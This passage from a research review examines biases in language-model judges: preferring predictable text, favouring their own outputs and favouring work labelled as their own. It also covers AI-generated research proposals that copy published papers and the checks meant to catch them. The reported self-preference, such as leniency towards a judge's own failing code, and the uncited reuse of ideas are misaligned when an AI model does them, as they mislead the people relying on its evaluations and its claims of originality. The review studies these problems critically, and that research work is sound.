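| 3 | 7.33 | 6.73 | 7.90 | 7.67 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.42 | 7.75 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.51 | 6.26 | 6.84 | 7.58 |

Experts also preferred predictable summaries, but the difference between their best-rated and worst-rated groups was 1.27, compared with 2.91 for GPT-4. Part of this gap could come from how each used the scale. If GPT-4 gave fewer 5s than the experts, its top group would contain only the very best summaries, which may also be the most predictable. But its lowest group was also more extreme, so this explanation would require GPT-4 to have given fewer of both the highest and lowest scores.

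The article columns show that the summaries GPT-4 rated 5 came from more predictable articles than those it rated 1, even though it was asked to rate only the summaries. The experts' ratings showed no such trend, so it is unlikely that predictable articles simply led to better summaries. The trend may arise because a summary repeats names and phrases from its article, so an article on an unusual subject has a less predictable summary. In that case, GPT-4's higher ratings for predictable summaries would also explain the trend in the articles.

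Stureborg and colleagues call this familiarity bias, after the psychological finding that people come to like things they have encountered before. However, they measured perplexity rather than exposure. News articles both spread widely online and follow a standard style, and either could make them predictable.

### Wataoka's measure of self-preference

Wataoka and colleagues set out to study self-preference and arrived at perplexity as a possible cause. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two chatbots' replies to the same question and vote for the better one. Eight of the chatbots served as judges. The researchers used the probabilities a judge gave to "A" and "B" as its verdict on each pair, and averaged them over both orders of the replies because judges often favour one position.

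Their measure compares how often a judge agrees with people in two situations:

bias = (agreement when people preferred the judge's own reply) − (agreement when people preferred the other reply)

People preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, a rate of 0.945. They preferred the other chatbot's reply in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of them, a rate of about 0.425. GPT-4's bias score is the difference between these rates, 0.520, the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had clearly positive scores, while three others had slightly negative ones.

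In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that, as a language model, it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

However, even a perfect judge could get a high bias score on this measure. Suppose GPT-4's reply is better in 900 out of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the worse reply 10% of the time. They will prefer GPT-4's reply in 820 pairs, 10 of them by mistake, and the other reply in 180 pairs, 90 of them by mistake. A judge that always picks the better reply will agree with voters in 810 of the 820 pairs (0.99) but only 90 of the 180 (0.50), for a bias of 0.49. Voters in the real data preferred GPT-4's reply 88% of the time, so mistaken or arbitrary votes could explain a good part of its bias score of 0.520. Such votes would also fit the negative scores, which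 belonged to some of the weakest chatbots in the collection.

### The perplexity comparison

Next, Wataoka and colleagues tested whether perplexity could explain self-preference. They sorted the pairs of replies into bins by the difference in perplexity between the two replies. In each bin, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first reply.

If a judge used predictability exactly as much as people do, the judge's rate and the voters' rate would match in every bin. For four of the six open models tested (Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B and an Open Assistant model), the judge's rate depended more strongly on perplexity than the voters' rate did.

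Wataoka and colleagues then split the pairs in each bin by whether one of the replies was the judge's own. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges were about as likely to choose their own reply as another model's. For all the judges, their own replies were also more predictable on average. The team concluded that self-preference may be a preference for predictable text, but later tests have cast doubt on this explanation.

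The evidence has a large gap because the researchers did not have GPT-4's token probabilities, so they could not test the judge with by far the largest bias. The Open Assistant model's results also fit their explanation poorly. It favoured predictable replies more than people did, and its own replies were more predictable to it, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative. The self-preference measure may be flawed, rather than the explanation.

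The researchers repeated the comparison with stronger models, using several versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Perplexity influenced all of these models' judgements more than it influenced the voters'. But the Chatbot Arena data had no votes on replies by these models, so this experiment could not connect perplexity to self-preference.

Binning by perplexity also doesn't control for other differences between replies, such as length. Long replies tend to have lower perplexity per token because the model has more context for the later words, and earlier studies had found that judges favour long replies. Part of the apparent preference for predictable text could therefore be a preference for length.

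### Does perplexity explain the preference for English?

If judges favour predictable text, they should favour languages that are common in their training data. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with exam questions in English and 14 other languages. For each question, they gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, a right and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language.

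Most judges were more accurate when the correct answer was the English one, which means they favoured the English answer whether or not it was correct. This preference was most consistent when the question was also in English. When the question was in another language, some judges favoured the answer in that language instead.

The researchers then compared the judges' preferences with the difference in log-perplexity between the two answers. Their main results are for M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained to judge text in many languages. The correlations were about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences.

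Even this modest link may not be a bias. If the question is the capital of France, a competent judge will assign "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" and also give it a higher mark, because it is correct. On questions with right answers, we would therefore expect some correlation between perplexity and preference.

M-Prometheus-14B also tended to prefer English when the difference in perplexity was the same. Zhou and colleagues checked this by predicting the model's preferences from perplexity alone, then from perplexity and language together. Adding language improved the prediction most for rarer languages such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese.

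So perplexity doesn't fully explain the preference for English, at least for this judge. Exposure is harder to rule out as the cause. A model splits Yoruba into more and smaller tokens than English, so equal perplexity per token doesn't mean two answers are equally predictable. The perplexity measurements were also noisy. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's own style so that phrasing alone wouldn't make it seem surprising, but they couldn't check all the rewrites by hand. This kind of noise makes perplexity look less important and language more important than they really are.

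The amount of training data doesn't explain everything either. When both answers were in the same language, judges were more accurate in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, although Italian is less common online.

### Newer judges

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts in total. They also calculated the likelihood each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of each answer.

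Judges tended to support the answer they found more likely, even after adjusting for the general quality of each family's answers and for other differences. A one-standard-deviation advantage in likelihood was associated with an increase of 0.144 in the log-odds of support, which would turn an even chance into about 54%. By comparison, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The adjustment for quality is limited because a family's average is a poor guide to which of two particular answers was better. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that likelihood causes the support.

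In the short-story study, Tutone and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. It tended to rate stories with lower perplexity higher on all 11 aspects of creativity, including novelty and surprise. But half of the stories were by AI, and the judge gave those nearly perfect marks, so any difference between AI and human stories could have produced this correlation. Among the human stories alone, the judge still tended to prefer the predictable ones, but so did people. Among the AI stories alone, the correlation was very weak and in the opposite direction, though the marks varied too little for a strong correlation.

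Training on human ratings might lead a model judge to give predictable text higher marks, since those ratings favour it. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this effect in two families of open models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. Their developers released a copy of each model after every stage of training, from the base model, which only predicts text, to the finished assistant. The researchers had every copy write short stories and judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

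Training made the stories more predictable. As measured by the other family's base model, stories by the trained OLMo 2 copies were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than those by the OLMo 2 base model, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising than those by its base model. But when the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one exceeded its base model's by even one percentage point. The experiment used only ten writing prompts, so it could have missed a small effect. The researchers estimate that the true increase could be up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

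This is evidence against one explanation of the bias, but not against the bias itself. OLMo 2's base model already slightly favoured predictable stories, and the study did not compare the judges with human readers.

A second experiment in the same study shows how hard it is to separate predictability from quality. The researchers tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make its writing less predictable. Making it choose words more randomly did, but one of the four stories they checked contradicted itself about whether a river still existed. They also tried picking the least predictable stories from an ordinary batch, but two of the four they checked were incoherent. Across both methods, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story in six of eight pairs, without knowing which story was which. They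 never gave the pairs to a model judge, because it might have preferred the predictable stories for being better.

None of these studies measures how much the leading models of 2026 rely on perplexity. Researchers could estimate this reliance using an open model's probabilities, as Ohi and colleagues did for GPT-3.5, though these may differ from the judge's own. Many current judges reason at length before giving a verdict, which could make them rely on predictability either less or more. Zhou and colleagues note that they did not examine this in their perplexity tests.

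### Does exposure itself raise marks?

The studies above all compare texts that already differed in predictability. To find out whether exposure raises a judge's marks, researchers would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they saw a given text, and have both grade it. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

Three studies have each done part of the experiment needed here, which would vary a model's exposure to texts and measure how it judges them. Banaei and colleagues inserted randomly chosen documents into a model's training data, but measured the probability the model then assigned to them, not its judgement of their quality. *LeakScale* (2026) varied models' exposure to test questions and measured how well the models answered them. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured a judge's verdicts on stories, but the training they studied changed the judge in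 many ways at once and did not vary its exposure to those stories.

A rough calculation suggests that seeing a text once in training would barely change how often a model judge prefers it. In the study by Nik Khah and Bahreini, the OLMo 2 base model became about 6 percentage points more likely to choose a story as better when the story's log-probability per token was higher by 1. Banaei and colleagues found that seeing a document once raised its log-probability per token by 0.0221 in a smaller OLMo 2 model. Multiplying the two gives an increase of 0.13 percentage points. In the same study by Banaei and colleagues, seeing 32 copies of a paper halved its perplexity, which raises the log-probability per token by 0.69 and would add about 4 percentage points. The two studies used different models and kinds of text, so these figures only indicate the likely scale.

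The calculation also assumes that exposure affects a judge only by making the wording more predictable. A model that has seen *A Tale of Two Cities* many times has probably also seen a lot of praise for it, and might give the opening chapter a high mark because of the book's reputation. Perplexity would not capture this. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to add the text to one model's training data and only reviews of it to another's.

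## Do judges favour their own writing because it is familiar?

A model's own output usually has low perplexity under that model, so if judges favour predictable text, they should favour their own answers. Many evaluations suggest that they do. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a catalogue of common flaws in evaluations by language models, explains self-preference this way, describing judges as "effectively equating textual quality with per-token likelihood". At least three other explanations also fit these results.

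| Explanation | Why the judge chooses its own answer | When the preference should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | The answer has low perplexity under the judge | When the competing answer is equally predictable |
| Self-recognition | The judge detects that it wrote the answer | When nothing reveals who wrote the answer |
| Better work | The answer really is better | When researchers count only cases where the judge's answer is worse |
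| Guessing | The judge can't tell which answer is right | When researchers subtract how often the judge picks other models' wrong answers |

A judge that prefers its own answers because they are better is not biased, and one that picks them by guessing is showing a lack of ability, not favouritism. A judge that chose at random between two answers would pick its own wrong answer half the time, so a study that counted every such choice as self-preference would report a rate of 50%. More than one explanation can be true at once. A strong model might write better answers than its rivals and still overrate its own bad ones.

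### Does recognising its own work make a judge prefer it?

The best-known evidence for self-recognition comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which also include human-written summaries. They then showed each model its own summary next to another one and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation. Swapping the order reversed 89% of Llama 2's preferences and 25% of GPT-4's.

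GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of the two other models and the human writers with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from the human ones.

The study had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, but comparing the models' scores is a way to check for bias without them. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average score of 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 0.6 against GPT-4's. If both models applied the same standard of quality, the two scores would add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.3. The real scores also added up to more than 1. Differences in quality therefore can't fully explain the scores, though each model might favour the style it writes in without recognising the summaries as its own.

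The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Both models then exceeded 90% accuracy, and their preference for their own summaries also rose. Across the fine-tuned versions, preference increased roughly linearly with recognition. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the summaries' length, vowel count or readability, followed the same trend. This suggests that fine-tuning doesn't raise self-preference unless it also raises recognition.

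Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation alone does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They changed recognition deliberately, which makes their design stronger than a comparison of existing models. But the training probably changed other things too. It made the models more confident in each choice. When a model chose the same summary in both orders, its average score moved towards 0 or 1, but when it chose by position, the two scores cancelled out and the average stayed near 0.5. If a model already leaned slightly towards its own summary on both questions, extra confidence alone would raise its scores on both. None of the unrelated tasks involved perplexity, so the models could also have learned to identify their own summaries by how predictable they were.

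The results for individual pairs of summaries are also mixed. If recognition drives preference, the two might be expected to correlate more strongly as recognition improves. After training on 500 articles, their rank correlation on XSUM rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

A model might also claim a summary as its own because it rates it as better. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether judges preferred the fine-tuned models' summaries to those by the original models, and found that they generally did not. This makes it unlikely that fine-tuning improved the writing, but it doesn't rule out that models claim the summaries they prefer.

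St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, found that models often favour their own writing because it is familiar. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, chatbot conversations, answers to safety questions, and code. When a model saw two texts, its answers to "which is your original output?" and "which is of higher quality?" were closely related. Across models, answers to one question accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in answers to the other, depending on the type of text.

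Recognition also depended on how strong the other model was. In the standard version of the two-text test, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judge's Chatbot Arena rating exceeded the other model's. Against much stronger models, judges did worse than chance because they identified the stronger model's text as their own. This could also explain why GPT-3.5 struggled to tell its summaries from GPT-4's in the earlier study.

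Some recognition remained after accounting for this. When the two writers had equal ratings, estimated accuracy was above 50% for 21 of the 23 model configurations tested with two texts, though many were not far above it.

St. Amand and colleagues then trained three smaller models to recognise their own text and used them as judges in AlpacaEval, where a judge ranks several models' answers to 805 instructions. After training on pairs of chatbot replies, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own answers 0.76 places higher on average, and Qwen 3 30B ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own answers lower in five of seven training conditions.

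They also trained models to identify another model's text as their own. After GPT-OSS 20B learned to do this with Qwen's answers, it ranked them 1.14 places higher than before. Qwen, trained to do the same with GPT-OSS 120B's answers, ranked those 0.33 places higher. If the training had only made the models better at telling styles apart, that would not obviously explain why they ranked this text higher.

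This is better evidence of a causal effect than the original correlation. However, the recognition and judging tasks both require the model to choose between texts, and the effect was largest where the tasks were most alike. A model trained to pick Qwen's text when asked "which is yours?" may have learned to pick it in any choice between texts. A useful control would train the model to answer "which did Qwen write?" instead. If it then preferred Qwen's text just as much, a belief about its own authorship would not be needed to explain the result.

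### Is the judge only guessing?

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and later has to judge between that answer and another model's "Canberra". If it chooses "Sydney", it may be favouring its own answer, or it may not know the capital, in which case it might choose "Sydney" whoever wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these possibilities by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. The correct answer stays the same, and the judge votes again. For each question x, they calculate

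Δs(x) = s(x, own, reference) − s(x, other, reference)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. The reference is a third model's answer that is better than both "own" and "other" according to an answer key or, on tasks without one, a panel of other models. If the judge votes for its own wrong answer, "Sydney", with probability 45% and for another model's wrong answer with probability 41%, then Δs is 4 percentage points. The researchers average Δs over all the questions the judge got wrong, and an average above zero indicates self-preference.

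They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. The table shows some of the results. A positive number in the last column means that the judge favoured its own losing answers over other models' losing answers.

| Judge | Task | Vote for its own losing answers | Difference from other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
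| Llama 3.2 3B | multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | maths problems | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | maths problems | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | programming | 15.3% | +0.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

The paper is inconsistent about its headline figure, 89.6%. The abstract describes the findings that remain statistically significant as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if most of the bias survives the control. The introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, which means that most of it disappears under the control.

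The detailed results support the introduction in showing that 89.6% is the average share of the measured bias that the control removes. They give the percentage reduction for each of 54 combinations of judge and task. The plain average is 89.6% without the four news-summary combinations and 93.5% with them.

That average includes some reductions of more than 100%, where the control reversed an apparent bias, and these offset the results of judges that kept a large bias. The underlying votes are easier to interpret. Averaged over the same 50 combinations, judges gave their own losing answers about 39% of the vote, only about 5 points more than they gave other models' losing answers. By this measure, about an eighth of the apparent bias remains.

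The remaining bias was statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations, and larger models tended to show more of it. On the exam questions, all five Qwen 2.5 judges had a significant bias, which rose steadily from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Guessing doesn't easily explain this pattern, because better judges should have to guess less.

One possible cause is that a judge repeats its own mistake. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is Australia's capital, it will favour "Sydney" over "Canberra" whoever wrote it, but might not favour another model's "Melbourne". To test this, Roytburg and colleagues restricted the comparison to other models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise. They were also similar when the comparison included only models with about the same overall accuracy as the judge.

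The control works less well for summaries, which are not simply right or wrong. GPT-4 gave its own losing XSUM summaries 47% of the vote and other models' losing summaries about 70%. These results cast doubt on the size of the self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues reported, but they don't show that GPT-4 undervalues its own writing. The other summaries came from newer models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have lost by a smaller margin. There were also only 59 to 173 losing summaries per combination.

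This control also cannot separate the effects of predictability and recognition. A judge's own wrong answer is likely to be both more predictable to it and easier for it to recognise than another model's, and either difference could produce the remaining bias.

### Does the preference survive at equal predictability?

Wataoka and colleagues found that most of the open models they tested as judges were about as likely to choose their own reply as another model's when the difference in perplexity was the same. A newer study made a similar comparison with more control over which answers were correct.

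In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade their own and each other's work against lists of yes-or-no criteria on three benchmarks. IFEval has instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas. In LiveCodeBench, the judge reads a piece of code and decides whether it passes a particular test. HealthBench has criteria for medical advice, some of them subjective, and the researchers used the majority verdict of five models as the correct answer.

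They first calculated how often a judge wrongly passes work that fails a criterion. Their measure of self-preference is a ratio:

ratio = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of those by models from other families, its ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Producing better work can't directly raise a judge's ratio, because the ratio counts only failures. A judge that is equally lenient towards all models still gets a ratio of 1.

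| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on LiveCodeBench is high partly because its denominator is very small. GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, so it rarely passed other models' failures. Its own code may also fail in subtler ways that are harder for any judge to notice. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and zero in the easiest one. But GPT-OSS 120B's ratio fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, too close to 1 to count as evidence of bias.

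Grouping by average difficulty doesn't account for mistakes that are especially hard for one model to see. If GPT-5 misreads a programming problem when it writes the code, it may misread the problem in the same way when it grades the code. It would then accept faulty code without favouring itself or preferring predictable text. GPT-OSS 120B's verdicts suggest that something like this could matter. It was even more lenient with GPT-5, its only relative in the study, than with itself (a ratio of 8.95 compared with 5.97). Self-recognition doesn't easily explain why a judge would favour a relative's work over its own. Shared mistakes could explain it, but so could GPT-5's errors being subtler.

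On HealthBench, the researchers compared GPT-5's verdicts on criteria that both it and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was more lenient towards itself, by a ratio of 1.30 when the other model was GPT-OSS 120B and 1.46 when it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because both models had failed the same criteria, differences in difficulty can't explain this leniency. Relative to how it scored the other models, GPT-5 gave itself an overall score about 4 points too high on a 100-point scale.

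Pombal and colleagues could also calculate perplexity for the nine open models. They sorted all 12 models' outputs into quarters by perplexity under each judge, and recalculated the ratio within each quarter. If predictability fully explained self-preference, the ratio would be about 1 in every quarter. In the lowest-perplexity quarter, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench. The other quarters are less informative, especially the upper ones, because few of a judge's own outputs had high perplexity.

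The LiveCodeBench result is evidence that predictability doesn't fully explain self-preference, at least for code. It isn't conclusive, because the judge's own outputs may still have been more predictable than the others in the same quarter. The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way, because the nine open judges showed almost no self-preference there, with overall ratios averaging about 0.99. GPT-5 did show a clear bias on HealthBench, but it was not part of the perplexity analysis because its developer doesn't release the necessary probabilities.

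Pombal and colleagues also asked the open judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not recognise. This fits the self-recognition explanation, but we would also expect it if models claim text that they judge to be good. A judge that overlooks a bug may rate the code highly and, for the same reason, claim to have written it. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare recognised and unrecognised outputs that the judge considered equally good.

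On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers side by side than when they checked one answer against criteria. Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges can identify their own answers more easily in a direct comparison. St. Amand and colleagues found that recognition was typically more accurate with two texts than with one.

### Telling a judge who wrote the work

Panickssery and colleagues changed what judges were told about authorship without changing the summaries themselves. They labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On the XSUM summaries, the swap led GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to switch their preference to the summary labelled as theirs. It made no clear difference on the CNN/DailyMail summaries or for Llama 2.

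Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested labels on work that contained no writing by the models. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, a list of 200 one-sentence constraints for a story, covering its events, characters, setting and style. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. Since all the sentences came from the same list, their wording could not reveal which model had chosen them. But the choices differed enough between models that a simple classifier could identify the model from its selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

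In the first experiment, every model scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, with no indication of who had made them. Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections among the best. Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own selections significantly lower than other models' selections.

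The researchers then adjusted for how strict each judge was and how highly the judges as a whole rated each model's selections. With all ten judges, a small self-preference of 0.18 points remained. It fell to 0.003 points when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave nearly everything similar marks. Such judges can appear biased without favouring anyone, because a model that makes poor selections but gives every selection about 5.5 will score its own work higher than the other judges do.

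Leaving out two judges after seeing their scores is debatable, but a second analysis supports the result. It kept all ten judges, allowed each its own level of self-preference, and found no significant average effect. The levels varied considerably between judges, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 points depending on the quality they scored. Some judges may therefore have favoured or penalised their own writing even though the average was near zero.

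In the second experiment, each judge scored 40 pairs of selections that it had rated about equally in the first. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model. The prompt described a selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", and each selection appeared under both labels. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label. The actual source of the selection changed the score by only 0.02 points, which was not significant.

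All ten judges gave work a higher score when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges both raised the score of work labelled as their own and lowered the score of work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the score of work labelled as its own, by 0.28 points, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the score of work labelled as another model's, by 0.34 points.

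Chae and colleagues repeated the label test on 90 research proposals that the models had written and another model had edited into a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24. It lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so the label doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion.

Chae and colleagues argue that their results are evidence against predictability as the main cause of self-preference. They reason that a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it, so it should have favoured them in the first experiment. But they did not measure perplexity, and it isn't clear that a judge's own selections were more predictable to it. Other people wrote the sentences, and the prompt listed them in random order. A model that tends to choose a certain sentence as useful for a story does not necessarily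 assign its wording a high probability. The first experiment may have removed differences in predictability along with differences in style.

The label experiment is more informative, because predictability can't explain why identical work scores higher under one label than under another. It shows that a statement about authorship is enough to bias a judge, but not that judges identify the author without a label, which the self-recognition explanation requires in most evaluations.

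### Comparisons with better human work

Epoch AI tested recent models on its own everyday work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) tested six models in a follow-up titled *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and reported that none met that standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

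People had judged the human work to be better, so quality can't explain this preference. Any of the other three explanations could. Models that struggle to pick out the key findings of a research project, as these did, may also struggle to recognise a good report. The models might also prefer AI work in general, rather than their own in particular. In Panickssery and colleagues' study, all three models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was written by a human. Epoch AI could test for a general preference by having each model compare the human work with another model's output, much as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers.

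### Which explanations survive?

The answer depends on the kind of evaluation. On questions with a right answer, guessing explains most of the votes judges give to their own wrong answers. It doesn't explain the 20-point bias of some larger models or GPT-5's leniency towards its own code. Shared blind spots are a plausible cause of that leniency, but nobody has yet separated their effect from favouritism.

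When judges score open-ended work without labels, differences in quality explain much of the gap between the scores they give their own work and other work. Quality differences don't explain GPT-5's 4-point bonus on HealthBench or the preference for inferior work that Epoch AI observed.

The evidence for a bias based on authorship is strong when a judge knows or is told that it is assessing its own work. This can happen in ordinary use, such as when a program asks a model to criticise and improve its own draft. Without such a label, the evidence for self-recognition is weaker, because models often claim text as their own when they already rate it highly.

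Predictability may contribute to self-preference, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. The most direct test, on code, found a clear bias even among the most predictable outputs. For essays, advice and other prose, the question is still open. A good test would pair the judge's own answers with another model's answers that people rate as equally good and that are equally predictable to the judge. If the judge still preferred its own, predictability could not be the reason.

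## Can a model judge whether a text or an idea is original?

Developers of AI research systems use models to judge which machine-generated ideas are new enough to pursue. Their novelty scores are easy to influence, as Chae and colleagues found when they labelled proposals as the judging model's own work. More fundamentally, nobody can tell whether a work is new without knowing what came before it.

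### Originality and surprise

A work is original to the extent that it differs from all earlier works, whereas perplexity measures how poorly one model predicts a text. A new theorem stated in textbook phrases can therefore have low perplexity, and a letter copied from a private archive can have high perplexity.

A judge can also recall earlier works and compare them with the one it is judging, but only if it has seen them. This gives four cases, depending on whether the work is new and whether the judge has seen its source. A new work has no source, so the table uses the closest earlier work instead.

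| Work | Judge has seen the source or closest earlier work | Judge has not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The judge can identify the copy if it recalls the source | The copy looks original |
| New | The judge can see what is new, but may mistake a common style for copying | The work looks original, but so would a copy |

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, show how much novelty checks depend on having the source paper. They took 95 machine learning papers published after the training cutoff of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the model could not have learned about them in training. They had Sonnet 4.6 disguise each paper as four new research proposals. The lightest disguise only changed the voice, and the heaviest started from a different theory. Several novelty checks, mostly taken from AI research systems and using Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, compared each proposal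 with a pool of up to 20 papers. The researchers ran every check twice, once with the original paper in the pool and once without it.

They also tested the checks on 400 machine-generated ideas that did not match earlier papers but partly matched later ones. A good check should accept these.

| Novelty check | Copies rejected, source in pool | Copies rejected, source removed | New ideas rejected |
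|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Si and colleagues | 100% | 94% | 96% |
| AI Scientist v1 | 100% | 24% | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 97% | 8% | 4% |
| ClaimNov | 97% | 5% | 1.5% |

ClaimNov, the researchers' own method, rejected 97% of the copied proposals when it had the source and 5% of the same proposals when it did not. Liu and colleagues count accepting a copy as correct once they have removed its source, because the proposal is then new compared with the remaining papers. In real use, the source would still exist and the check would have missed plagiarism.

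The filter by Si and colleagues caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything.

ClaimNov divides a proposal into a few claims, finds similar claims in earlier papers, and rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. A judge then uses these ratings to decide whether the proposal as a whole is original. When the researchers instead rejected any proposal with even one central claim that seemed to be covered, they wrongly rejected 57% of the new ideas. Most research builds on earlier work, so one old claim doesn't make a proposal unoriginal.

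These results probably overstate how well the better checks work. Finding the source among 20 papers is much easier than finding it in the whole literature, and the model that judged the proposals had also written the disguised versions.

### Plagiarism in AI research ideas

In 2024, Si and colleagues reported that experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested whether such proposals were new. They gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to assume plagiarism and look for the source. Gupta and Pruthi had generated 36 of the documents with Si and colleagues' system, and other teams had published the remaining 14 as showcases.

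The experts concluded that 18 of the 50 documents had copied their method from one or two papers or borrowed a large part of it from two or three. The source papers' authors confirmed this for 12 documents, or 24% of the 50. One was a showcase proposal, generated by Si and colleagues' system, for measuring a model's uncertainty. Every step of its method matched a published paper, but with new names. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the overlap.

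Experts who expect plagiarism may see too much of it, and the source papers' authors lowered four of the scores by at least two points on the five-point scale. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. The study included no human-written proposals, so it can't show whether people would have done better under the same scrutiny. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that models will routinely reuse ideas in this way, because they restate what they learned in training without the citations that would reveal the source.

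Gupta and Pruthi then tested whether models could catch such copying. They had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers and asked two models to identify them under three conditions.

| Model | Given the source paper | Searching an academic database | Relying on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |

GPT-4o may have scored better on memory only because it had written the copies. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often the models would mistake an original proposal for a copy. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies the researchers submitted.

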